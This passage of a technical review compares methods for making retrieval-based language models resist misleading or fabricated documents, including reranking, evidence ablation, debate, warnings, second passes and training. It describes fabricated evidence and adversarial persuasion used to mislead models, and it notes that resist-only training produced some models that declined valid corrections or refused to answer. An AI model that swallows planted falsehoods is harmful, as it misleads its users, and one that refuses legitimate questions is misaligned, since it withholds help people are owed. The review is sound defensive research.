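The user's own wording can also bias a search. A question such as "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" tends to bring up pages that share its false premise. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, propose a remedy called Counterfactual Risk Minimization, or CoRM-RAG. It changes the question and leaves the documents alone:

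1. A language model rewrites a question with a known answer in about five ways. Some versions contain a false belief, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?", and others add an irrelevant sentence.
2. The system searches with the plain question and with each rewritten one.
3. A teacher model answers every rewritten question with each document in turn. If it answers four of the five correctly with a certain document, that document scores 0.8.
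4. A small ranking model learns to predict these scores.
5. When a user asks a question, the ranking model sorts the 100 documents that the search returned and passes on the best ones. The system can decline to answer if none of them scores high enough.

The table shows the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly when different rankers chose its documents. The biased set has 3,610 questions, and about a third of them contain only an irrelevant sentence.

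| Ranker | Plain questions | Biased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reranker | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| Reranker trained on the same biased questions | 54.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o as reranker | 54.5% | 51.0% |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% |

CoRM-RAG beat the standard reranker by 11.7 points on biased questions, but also by 7.8 points on plain ones, so a large part of its lead is unrelated to bias. A reranker trained on the same biased questions is a fairer comparison. CoRM-RAG scored 4.6 points higher than that reranker on biased questions and 0.4 points lower on plain ones. Declining to answer the lower-scoring half of the biased questions helped more, with the system getting 78.0% of the rest right.

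A document gets a full score if the teacher model answers correctly with it, even when the teacher would have answered correctly without it. Subtracting the teacher's score without any document would show what the document contributes. The test puts the false claims in the question, so it does not show whether the ranker would reject a well-written false document.

### Removing or reversing the evidence

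Asking a question again with altered evidence shows what the first answer depended on. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, developed a version of this test called Fact-Ablated Evaluation:

1. The model reads a claim and a document, gives a verdict, and cites the sentences that support it.
2. A program deletes those sentences, and the model judges the claim again.
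3. The program deletes any newly cited sentences and repeats the process, for four rounds of deletion in all.

A model that relies on the document should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. The main measure is

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion / original accuracy).

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, judged 83.1% of claims correctly with all the evidence and 46.7% after the first deletion, a sensitivity of 43.8%. The next table gives accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims about facts in Wikipedia. The last two columns are calculated from the published sensitivity scores. The full document supports or refutes every claim, so a low figure in these columns means the model stopped giving a verdict it could no longer justify.

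| Model | All evidence | After first deletion | After fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on claims with their evidence made the Llama model more accurate but much less dependent on that evidence. The researchers' own method, REAL, which trains on matched pairs of inputs with and without the evidence, removed almost all of the unsupported verdicts. But on climate claims, the REAL model's initial accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

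A verdict can rightly stay the same after the first deletion if other sentences in the document support it. More importantly, the test measures whether a model's verdict depends on the evidence, not whether the model resists false evidence. A model that accepted every document would get a perfect score, because its verdict would disappear along with the evidence. REAL's result therefore doesn't indicate that it would reject a false document. Its training might even make false documents harder to reject, because it teaches the model to set aside its stored knowledge.

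Reversing the evidence gives a different result from removing it. In a second experiment, Amirshahi had five models verify scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours from news reports. The models often reversed their verdicts when the stance of the evidence changed. Together, the two results suggest that models tend to follow evidence that is present and often fall back on stored knowledge when it is removed. A tester who only removes the evidence might conclude that a model's verdicts don't depend on it, although the same model would follow a document with the opposite conclusion.

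An invented example shows how to combine the two tests. A user asks whether a new road layout reduced accidents at a junction, and the system finds one council report, which states that accidents fell from 50 in the year before the change to 35 in the year after. The tester asks the same question with four versions of the input, and the table shows how three models might answer.

| Version | Model A | Model B | Model C |
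|---|---|---|---|
| Original report: accidents fell, from 50 to 35 | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| No report | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Fell |
| Only the conclusion reversed: accidents rose, from 50 to 35 | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Conclusion and figures reversed: accidents rose, from 35 to 50 | Rose | Rose | Fell |

Model A repeats the report's conclusion even though the figures contradict it. Model B checks the conclusion against the figures but cannot verify the figures themselves. If the answer follows the document in every version, it adds nothing to what the document says. The system should then answer "The council's report says that accidents fell from 50 to 35" rather than "Accidents fell". The report may still be right, but the user is relying on the council for that claim, not on the model.

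Model C has some other basis for its answer, such as an earlier news story in its training data. That story gives the original report some independent support, as long as it wasn't based on the report. But if the true figures had changed since the model was trained, sticking to its answer would be a mistake.

As in other counterfactual tests, the versions should match in style and detail, and the tester should repeat each one several times. Even without repeats, the full test takes four model calls per question, which is manageable in an evaluation but a lot of computation for every user query.

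### Having a model argue the other side

A system can also generate the opposing case itself. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, describe a system, CF-Evolve, in which three copies of a language model have different roles. It works in five steps:

1. The Solver answers the question and explains its reasoning.
2. The Proposer reads the evidence and that reasoning, and suggests a hypothetical change to the case, such as removing a finding, replacing it or explaining it differently.
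3. The Verifier looks up reference material and judges whether the change and its supposed effect are plausible.
4. An acceptance rule decides whether to use the suggestion.
5. The Solver reconsiders the original question with the suggestion as a note. The facts of the case stay the same.

In one case, the Solver estimated that an intensive-care patient had an 85% chance of dying, based on the patient's severe acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. A counterfactual note then raised the possibility that the acidosis might be due to a reversible metabolic problem rather than continuing shock. The Solver lowered its estimate to 14%, and the patient survived.

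Only the Proposer is trained. People wrote its training examples, and experts checked them. Some examples correct a wrong answer, and others show when to keep a right one. The second kind is essential, because an early version that rewarded any change of answer encouraged good and bad changes alike. In a later comparison, training with 400 examples and with 533 both led to 36 corrections, but the number of right answers changed to wrong ones fell from seven with 400 examples to none with 533.

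In a test of 138 multiple-choice questions on medical diagnosis from DiagnosisArena, Qwen2.5-7B first answered 48 correctly. The system then adopted 41 interventions, all on the 90 questions that the model had answered wrong. Of these, 39 corrected the answer and two replaced it with a different wrong one, which raised the number of correct answers to 87, or 63.0%. The other 49 wrong answers stayed the same. The system harmed none of the right answers, but because only 48 were at risk, this result is still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 6%.

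The result also depends on the acceptance rule, which combined suggestions from three separately trained Proposers. Used alone, the Proposers made zero, one and two right answers wrong. A looser rule that ignored the Verifier's judgement of the evidence corrected 47 answers and made three right answers wrong. A rule that discarded every suggestion the Verifier rejected corrected only 27 and still made two right answers wrong. Checking the suggestions against medical literature therefore blocked many useful ones and prevented little harm.

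Results were weaker on other tasks. On 145 business questions, Llama3-8B corrected 23 wrong answers but changed 13 of its 65 right answers to wrong ones, a harm rate of 20%. It is also unclear how much of the improvement on DiagnosisArena comes from the opposing evidence, because the Proposer learned from training questions with known answers and may instead be passing on better knowledge of diagnosis. The diagnostic questions were not designed to contain misleading evidence, and many of the Solver's errors came from overlooking or misjudging true findings.

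Debate puts both sides in front of a judge. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ED2D, a debate system that classifies news claims as true or false. It has two teams of four model agents, and each team defends a fixed position. The teams make opening statements, rebut each other, debate freely and make closing statements. During the free debate, the system searches Wikipedia for facts about the claim, sorts them into supporting, refuting and neutral, and gives them to the teams. Judge agents then divide seven points between the teams on each of five criteria, including factuality and the reliability of sources.

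Since seven is odd, a criterion can never end in a tie. ED2D therefore always returns a verdict, even when the search finds nothing useful. A developer who wants the system to report insufficient evidence would need to change the scoring.

The table shows results with GPT-4o on 448 claims that professional fact-checkers judged in the first half of 2025. The middle columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

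| Method | False claims identified (of 252) | True claims accepted (of 196) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 160 | 109 | 60.0% |
| Simple debate between two agents | 177 | 130 | 68.5% |
| Structured debate without a search | 193 | 139 | 74.1% |
| ED2D | 203 | 146 | 77.9% |

The model also accepted more true claims, so it had not merely become more sceptical. But debate had only a small advantage when other methods had evidence too, with a direct answer reaching 69.4% and the simple debate 70.7%. ED2D's further gain may come from its opposing teams, its longer process or its panel of judges, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

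ED2D was wrong about 99 of the 448 claims, including 50 true claims that it called false. To measure the consequences, Han, Ma and colleagues showed its debates to people, who then judged the claims. One group of 100 saw claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and another 100 saw claims it had got wrong. The table gives the share of claims that readers judged correctly.

| Claims shown | No explanation | ED2D debate | Professional fact-check | Both |
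|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D correct | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, ED2D correct | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

A mistaken debate misled readers about as much as a correct one helped them. At ED2D's accuracy of 77.9%, readers would still gain about 8 points on average, though this estimate is rough because different people saw the correct and the mistaken debates. Readers judged more claims correctly with a professional fact-check beside a mistaken debate than with no explanation, but fewer than with the fact-check alone.

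### When the counter-evidence is false

The main objection to this approach is that a model that accepts evidence at face value will also accept false counter-evidence, so a system that has found a true document may then abandon the right answer.

How much opposing evidence helps depends largely on whether it is easier to find against false claims than against true ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and that a search finds a credible refutation for 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. The search then finds refutations of 60 false claims and 90 true ones. A model that always accepted the refutation would correct 60 answers and make 90 correct answers wrong. A refutation still lowers the chance that a claim is true from 90% to 60%, so it should make the model less confident in the claim but not lead it to reverse its answer.

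A model that writes counter-evidence on request can produce a case against all 1,000 claims. The existence of such a case is not evidence about whether a claim is true, although the case may mention a fact that somebody can check. A developer should never present model-written counter-evidence as a retrieved document. CF-Evolve handles this better than most systems because its notes mark the changes as hypothetical.

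Experiments with conflicting documents bear directly on the objection, since a false document shown after a true one serves as false counter-evidence. In the *MisleadQA* test of document order, a false document shown after a true one misled models on only about 4% of questions. Showing a true document after a false one cut the share of false answers from about 75% to 38%.

If these figures are comparable, adding the second statement gains about 37 points on misleading contexts and loses at most about 4 on correct ones. By the break-even rule for remedies, it does more good than harm when more than roughly 10% of the original contexts are misleading. However, the models could answer all of these questions without help, and the loss would probably be larger on questions they cannot check. Amirshahi found that models' verdicts were unstable when two documents conflicted and changed with the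 order of the documents.

ED2D reports a similar comparison with human readers. They judged 82.8% of true claims correctly when given an accurate professional explanation, but 75.6% when also given a debate that wrongly called the claim false. With no explanation, they judged 68.8% correctly, so the debate reduced the benefit of the accurate explanation without eliminating it.

How often the first answer is right matters as well. Han, Wang and colleagues derive a rule for when to show a model a counterfactual. If corrections and harms count equally, showing it pays only when

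w · c > (1 − w) · h,

where w is the chance that the first answer is wrong, c is the chance of correcting a wrong answer, and h is the chance of spoiling a right one. On the business questions, Llama3-8B was wrong 55% of the time at first, corrected 29% of its wrong answers and spoiled 20% of its right ones. The net gain was 6.9 points. With the same c and h, a model that was wrong only 20% of the time would lose about 10 points, and the break-even point is an error rate of about 41%.

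A stronger model would probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones. But a developer cannot assume that counter-evidence that helped a weak model will help a strong one. The developer needs to measure separately how often counter-evidence turns a right answer into a wrong one. This test needs questions where the original document is true, with false counter-evidence that is as detailed and well written as true counter-evidence.

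## Warnings, second readings and routing

Opposing evidence adds new claims to the prompt, and those claims may also be false. A warning that the text may be wrong adds no claims about the subject, and the model still has to work out whether the text is wrong.

### A fixed warning

The simplest warning is a sentence or two that the developer adds to every prompt. Sun and colleagues tested one on two small open models. They warned the models that external context may be unreliable, and instructed them to solve the task independently if the context conflicted with the problem. The wording was the same in every prompt, so it didn't indicate which contexts were misleading. The table shows the results on MIST, in per cent.

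| Condition | Qwen3-4B | With warning | Llama-3.2-3B | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 94.5 | 92.8 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Misleading | 62.5 | 80.2 | 54.4 | 62.0 |
| Correct | 98.1 | 96.5 | 78.5 | 77.2 |
| Irrelevant | 92.6 | 94.0 | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| SC2W | 35.0 | 18.3 | 31.5 | 21.6 |

The warning has a large effect for something that takes a minute to add. With it, Qwen3-4B gained 17.7 points when the context was misleading and lost 1.6 when it was correct. By the break-even rule, the warning helps overall if more than about 8% of contexts are misleading. For Llama-3.2-3B, which gained 7.6 points and lost 1.3, the threshold is about 15%. Both thresholds are rough because the losses are small compared with the margins of error. If Qwen3-4B's true loss were 3 points, for example, its threshold would be about 14%.

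Sun and colleagues take the loss of accuracy with correct context as a sign that the warning makes models distrust all context, but their figures don't support this very well. The warning also lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.7 points with no context, when there was nothing to distrust. Correct context improved the model's accuracy by 3.6 points without the warning and by 3.7 points with it, so the model apparently used good context as much as before. In Llama-3.2-3B, the benefit of correct context fell only from 9.0 to 8.2 points with the warning. A developer can avoid the loss on questions without context by adding the warning only when the prompt contains outside text.

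The warning probably worked because models can check the answers to MIST's questions themselves. Telling a model to "solve the task independently" doesn't help when it can't answer the question without the document. General advice to be careful helped much less in tests where models had to judge whole documents. The models that Mo and colleagues tested mostly accepted absurd trial reports even when told to read sceptically, and o3 repeated figures from fan fiction despite an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

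Small changes in wording can also have unwanted effects. The MisleadQA instruction that allowed models to abstain made them decline most questions they could have answered, and the TrustSwap prompt usually made verdicts depend more on source labels. A developer therefore has to test the exact wording with both correct and misleading context.

Sun and colleagues did not test the warning on a frontier model, where there is less to gain. Misleading context lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 9.9 points. Even if a warning recovered all of them, a loss of 1.6 points with correct context would mean that the warning helped overall only when more than about 14% of contexts were misleading.

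### Telling the model to ignore the outlet

A warning can also name the influence the model should resist. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied how a news outlet's name affects vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles under the mastheads of eight outlets, including Reuters and the *National Enquirer*. Each article had two versions with the same facts, one citing named people and public records and the other relying on anonymous sources and sensational language.

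They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The poorly sourced version averaged log-odds of +1.58 (about 83% "yes") under a reputable masthead and −4.21 (about 1.5%) under a low-rated one. Good sourcing raised the average for low-rated outlets only to −1.00 (about 27%).

A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the gap between the mastheads by 89%, compared with 41% for directly adjusting the model's internal calculations. The instruction also made the model respond more to the quality of the sourcing. When asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model had answered almost entirely from the text, so it could already recognize that quality.

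The 89% figure measures how much influence the outlet's name lost, not how much more accurate the model became. The question was about the source, so the outlet's name was relevant. The model's ranking of the eight outlets also agreed closely with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings (correlation 0.88). So the instruction suppressed mostly sound information of the kind that reliability labels are meant to supply.

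Telling a model to ignore the outlet makes sense when an attacker can copy a masthead, or when the developer's program already supplies a better rating. It is less useful for models that rely on the outlet less. Of the seven models that Liao and Cao compared, five gave the outlet more weight than the sourcing, and two gave it less. The instruction may also fail elsewhere. Liao and Cao cite research by Khan and colleagues (2026) in which twelve text-only models kept their preferences for certain sources despite explicit instructions to ignore them.

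### Deceptive Intent Shielding

A fixed warning is the same for a forged report and a genuine one. Deceptive Intent Shielding, the remedy that Wan and colleagues propose, writes a separate warning for each piece of evidence. The idea is that a reader who can't refute a fabricated report may still recognize what it is trying to make people believe. The procedure has four steps:

1. A second model, called the analyst, receives the claim and one piece of evidence.
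2. It explains how the evidence could change public belief in the claim, and issues a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true.
3. The system puts the analyst's text in front of the evidence.
4. The main model reads both and rates its belief in the claim from 1 to 5.

Each claim in the MisBelief test set comes with three pieces of fabricated evidence, so the procedure takes three extra model calls per claim. The table shows the mean belief in the hardest claims.

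| Main model | No evidence | Evidence, no warning | GPT-4.1 as analyst | GPT-5 as analyst | Qwen2.5-72B as analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

The warnings lowered belief in every case, but no model returned to the level it had without evidence. The fabricated evidence had raised GPT-5's belief by 1.97 points. Warnings from GPT-4.1 reversed 56% of that rise, while those from GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-72B reversed 27% and 20%.

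The results are similar when each rating of 3 or lower counts as a correct rejection. GPT-5 rejected 95.3% of the hardest claims when given no evidence and 25.6% when given evidence. Warnings raised the share rejected with evidence to 64.4% with GPT-4.1 as analyst, 47.5% with GPT-5 and 40.5% with Qwen2.5-72B.

GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it had also written the false claims and the evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model is particularly good at recognizing deceptive patterns like its own. The experiment cannot rule out that GPT-4.1 also writes blunter warnings. A developer rarely knows which model wrote a forgery, so the results with the other two analysts are a better guide to practice.

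When GPT-5 was both analyst and main model, its own warnings lowered its belief from 3.91 to 3.37. So a second, separate call with a different question can make a model more doubtful, even without a new source or a stronger model.

### Whether honest evidence would get the same warning

The method works as intended only if the analyst can tell deceptive evidence from honest evidence. Wan and colleagues tested the method's feasibility by asking GPT-5 to classify each piece of fabricated evidence as direct support for the claim, indirect support, or neither. GPT-5 classified about 99% of the evidence as direct or indirect support. Two human experts rated 200 pairs of claims and evidence and found clear support in 90% of them.

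But honest evidence also supports claims, so a sound clinical trial showing that a drug works would fall into the same category as a forged one. The feasibility test shows that models can tell which conclusion a text favours, but it does not show whether they can detect deceit.

The analyst's prompt has the same flaw. It requires a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, so an analyst that followed it literally would warn about every honest document that supports a true claim. Wan and colleagues tested only false claims with fabricated evidence, so their results are compatible with blanket distrust of evidence. Nobody knows how often the analyst would warn about honest evidence or how far belief in true claims would fall.

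These results are also compatible with the analyst judging whether claims are true, which would make its warnings more useful. In one example, the false claim is that an X-ray of a portrait showed Bonnie Prince Charlie to be a woman in disguise. The analyst's warning described the intent behind the evidence, but also said that the claim had no credible scholarly support and that the evidence was probably fabricated. That factual judgement came from stored knowledge, and an analyst with such knowledge might write a milder warning, or none, for a true claim. Its knowledge would help less with the hardest claims, which stay close to the true story.

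How much a warning should count depends on how much more often it appears on false documents than on honest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of documents are false and the analyst warns about 99% of the false ones.

| Honest documents that get a warning | Chance that a document with a warning is false |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 92% |

In the first row, the warning carries no information, because a document with a warning is no more likely to be false than any other. A model that lowered its belief anyway would be making a mistake.

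The missing test would be easy to build, because the genuine news articles behind MisBelief's false claims could also supply true claims and honest evidence of similar length and style. The test should also compare the analyst's warnings with a fixed warning placed in front of every document, to find out whether the analyst's text adds anything to a plain reminder to be careful. Human ratings don't settle the question either, because the experts who rated 75% of the warnings as helpful saw only warnings about fabricated evidence.

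### Why a second reading can repeat the error

Even an accurate warning may not be enough, because the main model still reads the false text. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, studied this problem using wrong solutions instead of false documents. They gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, along with one or two failed attempts by other models. They prompted each model to verify each attempt before writing its own solution.

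The test problems were ones that strong open models solved only some of the time. One wrong draft typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and some small models lost far more. For example, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 58.6% to 20.5% on 21 competition problems. The strongest models were affected much less. Across four sets of competition problems, one wrong draft lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points for GPT-5 and about 4 for Gemini 3 Pro, and each model had at least one set where its accuracy did not fall. Each set has only 10 to 21 problems, so the smaller differences mean little.

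Cheng and colleagues then told the open models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. The exception was a general-knowledge test, where a model can recall the answer without reasoning step by step.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so a program can compare the structure of two solutions. Models wrote solutions more similar to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not, even if the prompt said that the draft was wrong. The draft had influenced how they approached the problem, which goes beyond copying its answer.

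When the models themselves judged the draft incorrect, the Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate. These figures cover only the cases in which the model was right about the draft, and those may well be the easier ones.

GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its previous answer, but taking a majority vote over independent answers steadily improved it. Voting does not remedy misleading evidence, though, if every call to the model reads the same false document.

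Cheng and colleagues also tried two ways of cleaning up the wrong draft before the model used it. In one, the model revises the draft. In the other, it first writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, then keeps only the draft's correct and useful steps. The table shows accuracy on 132 difficult science questions from the GPQA test.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Draft revised | Draft filtered |
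|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 68.5% |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 35.3% | 35.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 27.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 25.2% | 45.3% |

Revision helped only the two GPT-OSS models and made three of the others slightly or clearly worse. Filtering brought every model to within about 4 points of its score without a draft, or above it. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the strategy, which the wrong draft could not influence. Filtering worked less well on a code-reasoning task, where Qwen3-32B scored 62.9% with it and 75.8% without a draft.

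Filtering at least doubles the number of calls, while starting again without the draft would take only one and give the score in the first column. The extra calls are worthwhile only if some drafts contain something useful, and the same applies to documents. If the model can answer a question without the suspect document, the simplest second pass is a fresh call that leaves it out. Otherwise, somebody has to extract what is useful from the document.

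A wrong draft is a worked solution to the same problem, so it may steer a model's reasoning more than a false statement in a web page does. Still, the experiments suggest how to design a second pass. It should not begin by showing the model its first answer and asking whether that answer is right. It is safer to separate reading from deciding:

1. One call answers the question without any documents.
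2. Another call lists what each document claims, who published it and what support it gives, without answering the question.
3. A final call receives the question, the independent answer and the list, and decides.

The false claim still reaches the final call, but without the persuasive prose around it. Cheng and colleagues' filter is similar because it also has the model form a view before reading the doubtful text. Their results do not show how well this design would work with documents.

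### Which cases to send to a second pass

A second reading takes time and money, and it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Routing limits both problems by selecting which cases get a second reading. It needs a trigger, which is something the system can detect without access to the right answer.

| Trigger | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The answers with and without the evidence differ | One call per question | Also fires when the evidence corrects the model |
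| The documents contradict each other | A comparison of the documents | Misses a false document that appears alone |
| A source has a low rating or none | Ratings for the sources | Misses false text on trusted sites |
| The model's confidence is low | Little, if the model reports it | Misses confident errors |
| The response mentions a conflict | None | Most responses do not mention one |

The weakness in the last row is serious. In tests by Luo and colleagues, models were more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned the conflict, so this trigger would miss many of the cases that most need a second pass.

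Comparing the model's answers with and without the evidence is a more thorough trigger. By definition, the model would not have made a misleading-evidence error without the evidence, so the comparison catches every such error except those missed because of random variation between runs.

The trigger also flags cases in which the evidence helped. In the MIST results for Qwen3-4B, misleading context turned 331 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and about 11 from wrong to right, while correct context turned at least 36 from wrong to right. If 10% of contexts were misleading and 90% were correct, the trigger would flag about 33 harmful changes and at least 33 helpful ones among 1,000 questions.

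A flag of this kind therefore doesn't show which answer to keep, and Pham Van and Tran found the same limit in their measure of conflict. Always keeping the answer the model gave without the evidence would mean distrusting all evidence.

A second pass that chose the right answer whenever one of the two answers was right would raise Qwen3-4B's accuracy with misleading context from 62.5% to about 95.6%. If 10% of contexts were misleading, that would add about 3.3 points to overall accuracy, compared with about 0.3 points for the fixed warning. A real second pass would gain less than 3.3 points, and might do worse than the warning.

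The comparison is much less useful when the model doesn't know the answer, because its answer without the evidence is a guess that nearly every good document will contradict. For such questions, source ratings and contradictions between documents are better triggers for a second pass, which should look for another independent source instead of asking the model to think again. If it finds none, the system can attribute the claim to the document or decline to answer.

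### Weighing repairs against harm

Whether routing pays depends on five quantities. Let w be the share of first answers that misleading evidence has made wrong, and assume for simplicity that all the others are right. The trigger catches a share d of the misled answers, and the second pass repairs a share r of those it receives. The trigger also flags a share f of the right answers, and the second pass spoils a share s of these. Accuracy then changes by

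w · d · r − (1 − w) · f · s.

In an invented example, misleading evidence makes 100 of 1,000 first answers wrong. The trigger flags 80 of them, and the second pass corrects half of those, or 40. The trigger also flags 20% of the 900 right answers, or 180, and the second pass makes a tenth of those wrong, or 18. The net gain of 22 right answers raises accuracy from 90.0% to 92.2%.

Sending every case to a second pass would correct 50 wrong answers and spoil 90 right ones, a net loss of 4 points. Routing makes the second pass useful here because most of the right answers skip it. Han, Wang and colleagues' rule for showing a model a counterfactual is the special case in which every answer gets a second pass, so d and f both equal 1.

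The result also depends heavily on how many answers are misled in the first place.

| First answers misled | Routed second pass | Second pass for every case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.2 points | −8.8 points |
| 5% | +0.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 10% | +2.2 points | −4.0 points |
| 20% | +6.4 points | +2.0 points |

With these rates, routing breaks even when about 4.8% of first answers are misled, compared with 16.7% for a second pass on every case. The share of misled answers, w, is smaller than the share of misleading contexts because not every misleading context misleads the model. If 10% of contexts are misleading and a third of these mislead the model, w is only about 3%, and this routing system would lower accuracy.

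Reducing false alarms is often the best improvement. In the example with 10% misled answers, catching 90% of errors instead of 80% raises the net gain from 2.2 to 2.7 points. Halving the false alarms raises it to 3.1 points and avoids 90 second passes. Halving the share of right answers that the second pass spoils improves accuracy by the same amount but doesn't reduce the number of second passes.

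The formula may somewhat overstate the benefit of a second pass. It treats r and s as fixed, but the right answers that a trigger flags are probably less secure, so a second pass can spoil them more easily. A developer should therefore measure s on flagged cases rather than on a random sample of right answers. The formula also leaves out answers that were wrong for other reasons. A second pass may correct some of these, which is welcome but doesn't show that the model resists misleading evidence.

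If the trigger for a second pass is a comparison of the model's answers with and without documents, the example takes an average of 2.26 calls per question. Every question takes two calls for the first answers, and 26% take a third for the second pass. A design that separates reading from deciding takes more calls, although it can reuse the answer given without documents.

Experiments so far have tested only parts of such a system. Sun and colleagues added their warning to every question, Wan and colleagues added theirs to every piece of false evidence, and Cheng and colleagues studied the effects of a wrong draft in the prompt. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence, from the trigger through a second pass with a warning to the final answer, on both misleading and correct context.

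Such a test could use MIST's four conditions, plus questions that the model can't answer alone. It would report the shares of answers flagged, repaired and spoiled in each condition, and compare the system with three simpler ones:

- a fixed warning on every question;
- the same second pass on a random sample of equal size;
- the same number of calls spent on independent answers and a majority vote.

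The trigger would add nothing if the random sample did as well, and the developer could skip the extra calls if the fixed warning did as well.

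## Training a model against misleading evidence

Training changes the model's parameters, so the trained model needs no special prompt or extra calls, whereas a warning or a second reading must be applied again for every question. The developer needs a model that can be fine-tuned and has to decide which behaviour to reward. This choice matters because a model trained only on misleading text can earn its reward by rejecting all the text it is given.

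### Recognizing false documents

An early approach taught a model to detect false documents while it learned to answer questions. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, started from a model with two parts: an encoder, which converts each document into a numerical representation, and a decoder, which writes the answer from those representations. They added a small classifier, called a discriminator, and trained all three together:

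1. A search returns several documents, and a program replaces the right answer in some of them with another name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan.
2. The encoder reads each document together with the question.
3. The discriminator predicts from the encoder's output whether the program altered the document.
4. The decoder writes an answer using all the documents.
5. Training rewards both correct answers and correct predictions about the documents.

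With 35% of the documents altered, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 30.6% to 36.4%. With no altered documents, it stayed at about 63%, so the discriminator did not make the model reject good evidence. In a test with 25% altered documents, about 96% of the documents the discriminator flagged as false were false, but it flagged only 65% of the false ones.

Hong and colleagues also gave the discriminator's predictions to GPT-3.5, which was poor at finding the altered documents on its own. At the 35% level, the predictions raised its score from 24.2% to 28.6%, still below the 36.8% it scored without any documents.

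Swapping names also made some documents inconsistent: in 27.5% of a sample, the new name did not fit the rest of the text. One passage, for example, gave Victoria's Secret a new founder but left his wife with the old surname. False documents written by GPT-4 had no such mismatches and misled GPT-3.5 more often. The discriminator could handle both kinds only after training on both. This suggests that it partly learned how the false documents were made, and a developer cannot collect examples of every method.

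### Teaching a model to resist and to yield

Later work trained models on arguments about the answer. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced *persuasion-balanced training*, in which two small models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, they generate several alternative replies, some stubborn and some accommodating. A program follows each reply through the rest of the conversation and counts how many right answers it leads to.

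The researchers made training examples from pairs of replies with different scores. Half the examples reward keeping a right answer under pressure, and half reward giving up a wrong answer after a valid correction. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the higher-scoring replies, then applied DPO. For comparison, they trained other models only to resist pressure or only to accept corrections.

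The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-70B. The misinformation column comes from a separate test, in which an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

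Training only to resist was the best method when judged by misinformation alone, with a reduction of 45.69 points. But the model refused most valid corrections and did not keep more of its right answers in the trivia conversations. The method's results also varied widely between training runs, and some runs produced a model that declined to answer questions. Balanced training made the model slightly less resistant to misinformation but improved both other measures.

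Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made a balanced 8B model change its answer. The probabilities the model assigned to its original answer and to the alternative predicted its decision with about 96% accuracy. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. The model had evidently learned to compare the plausibility of the two answers. This works for trivia because the model's stored knowledge usually makes the right answer seem more plausible, but it helps little when the model knows nothing about the subject.

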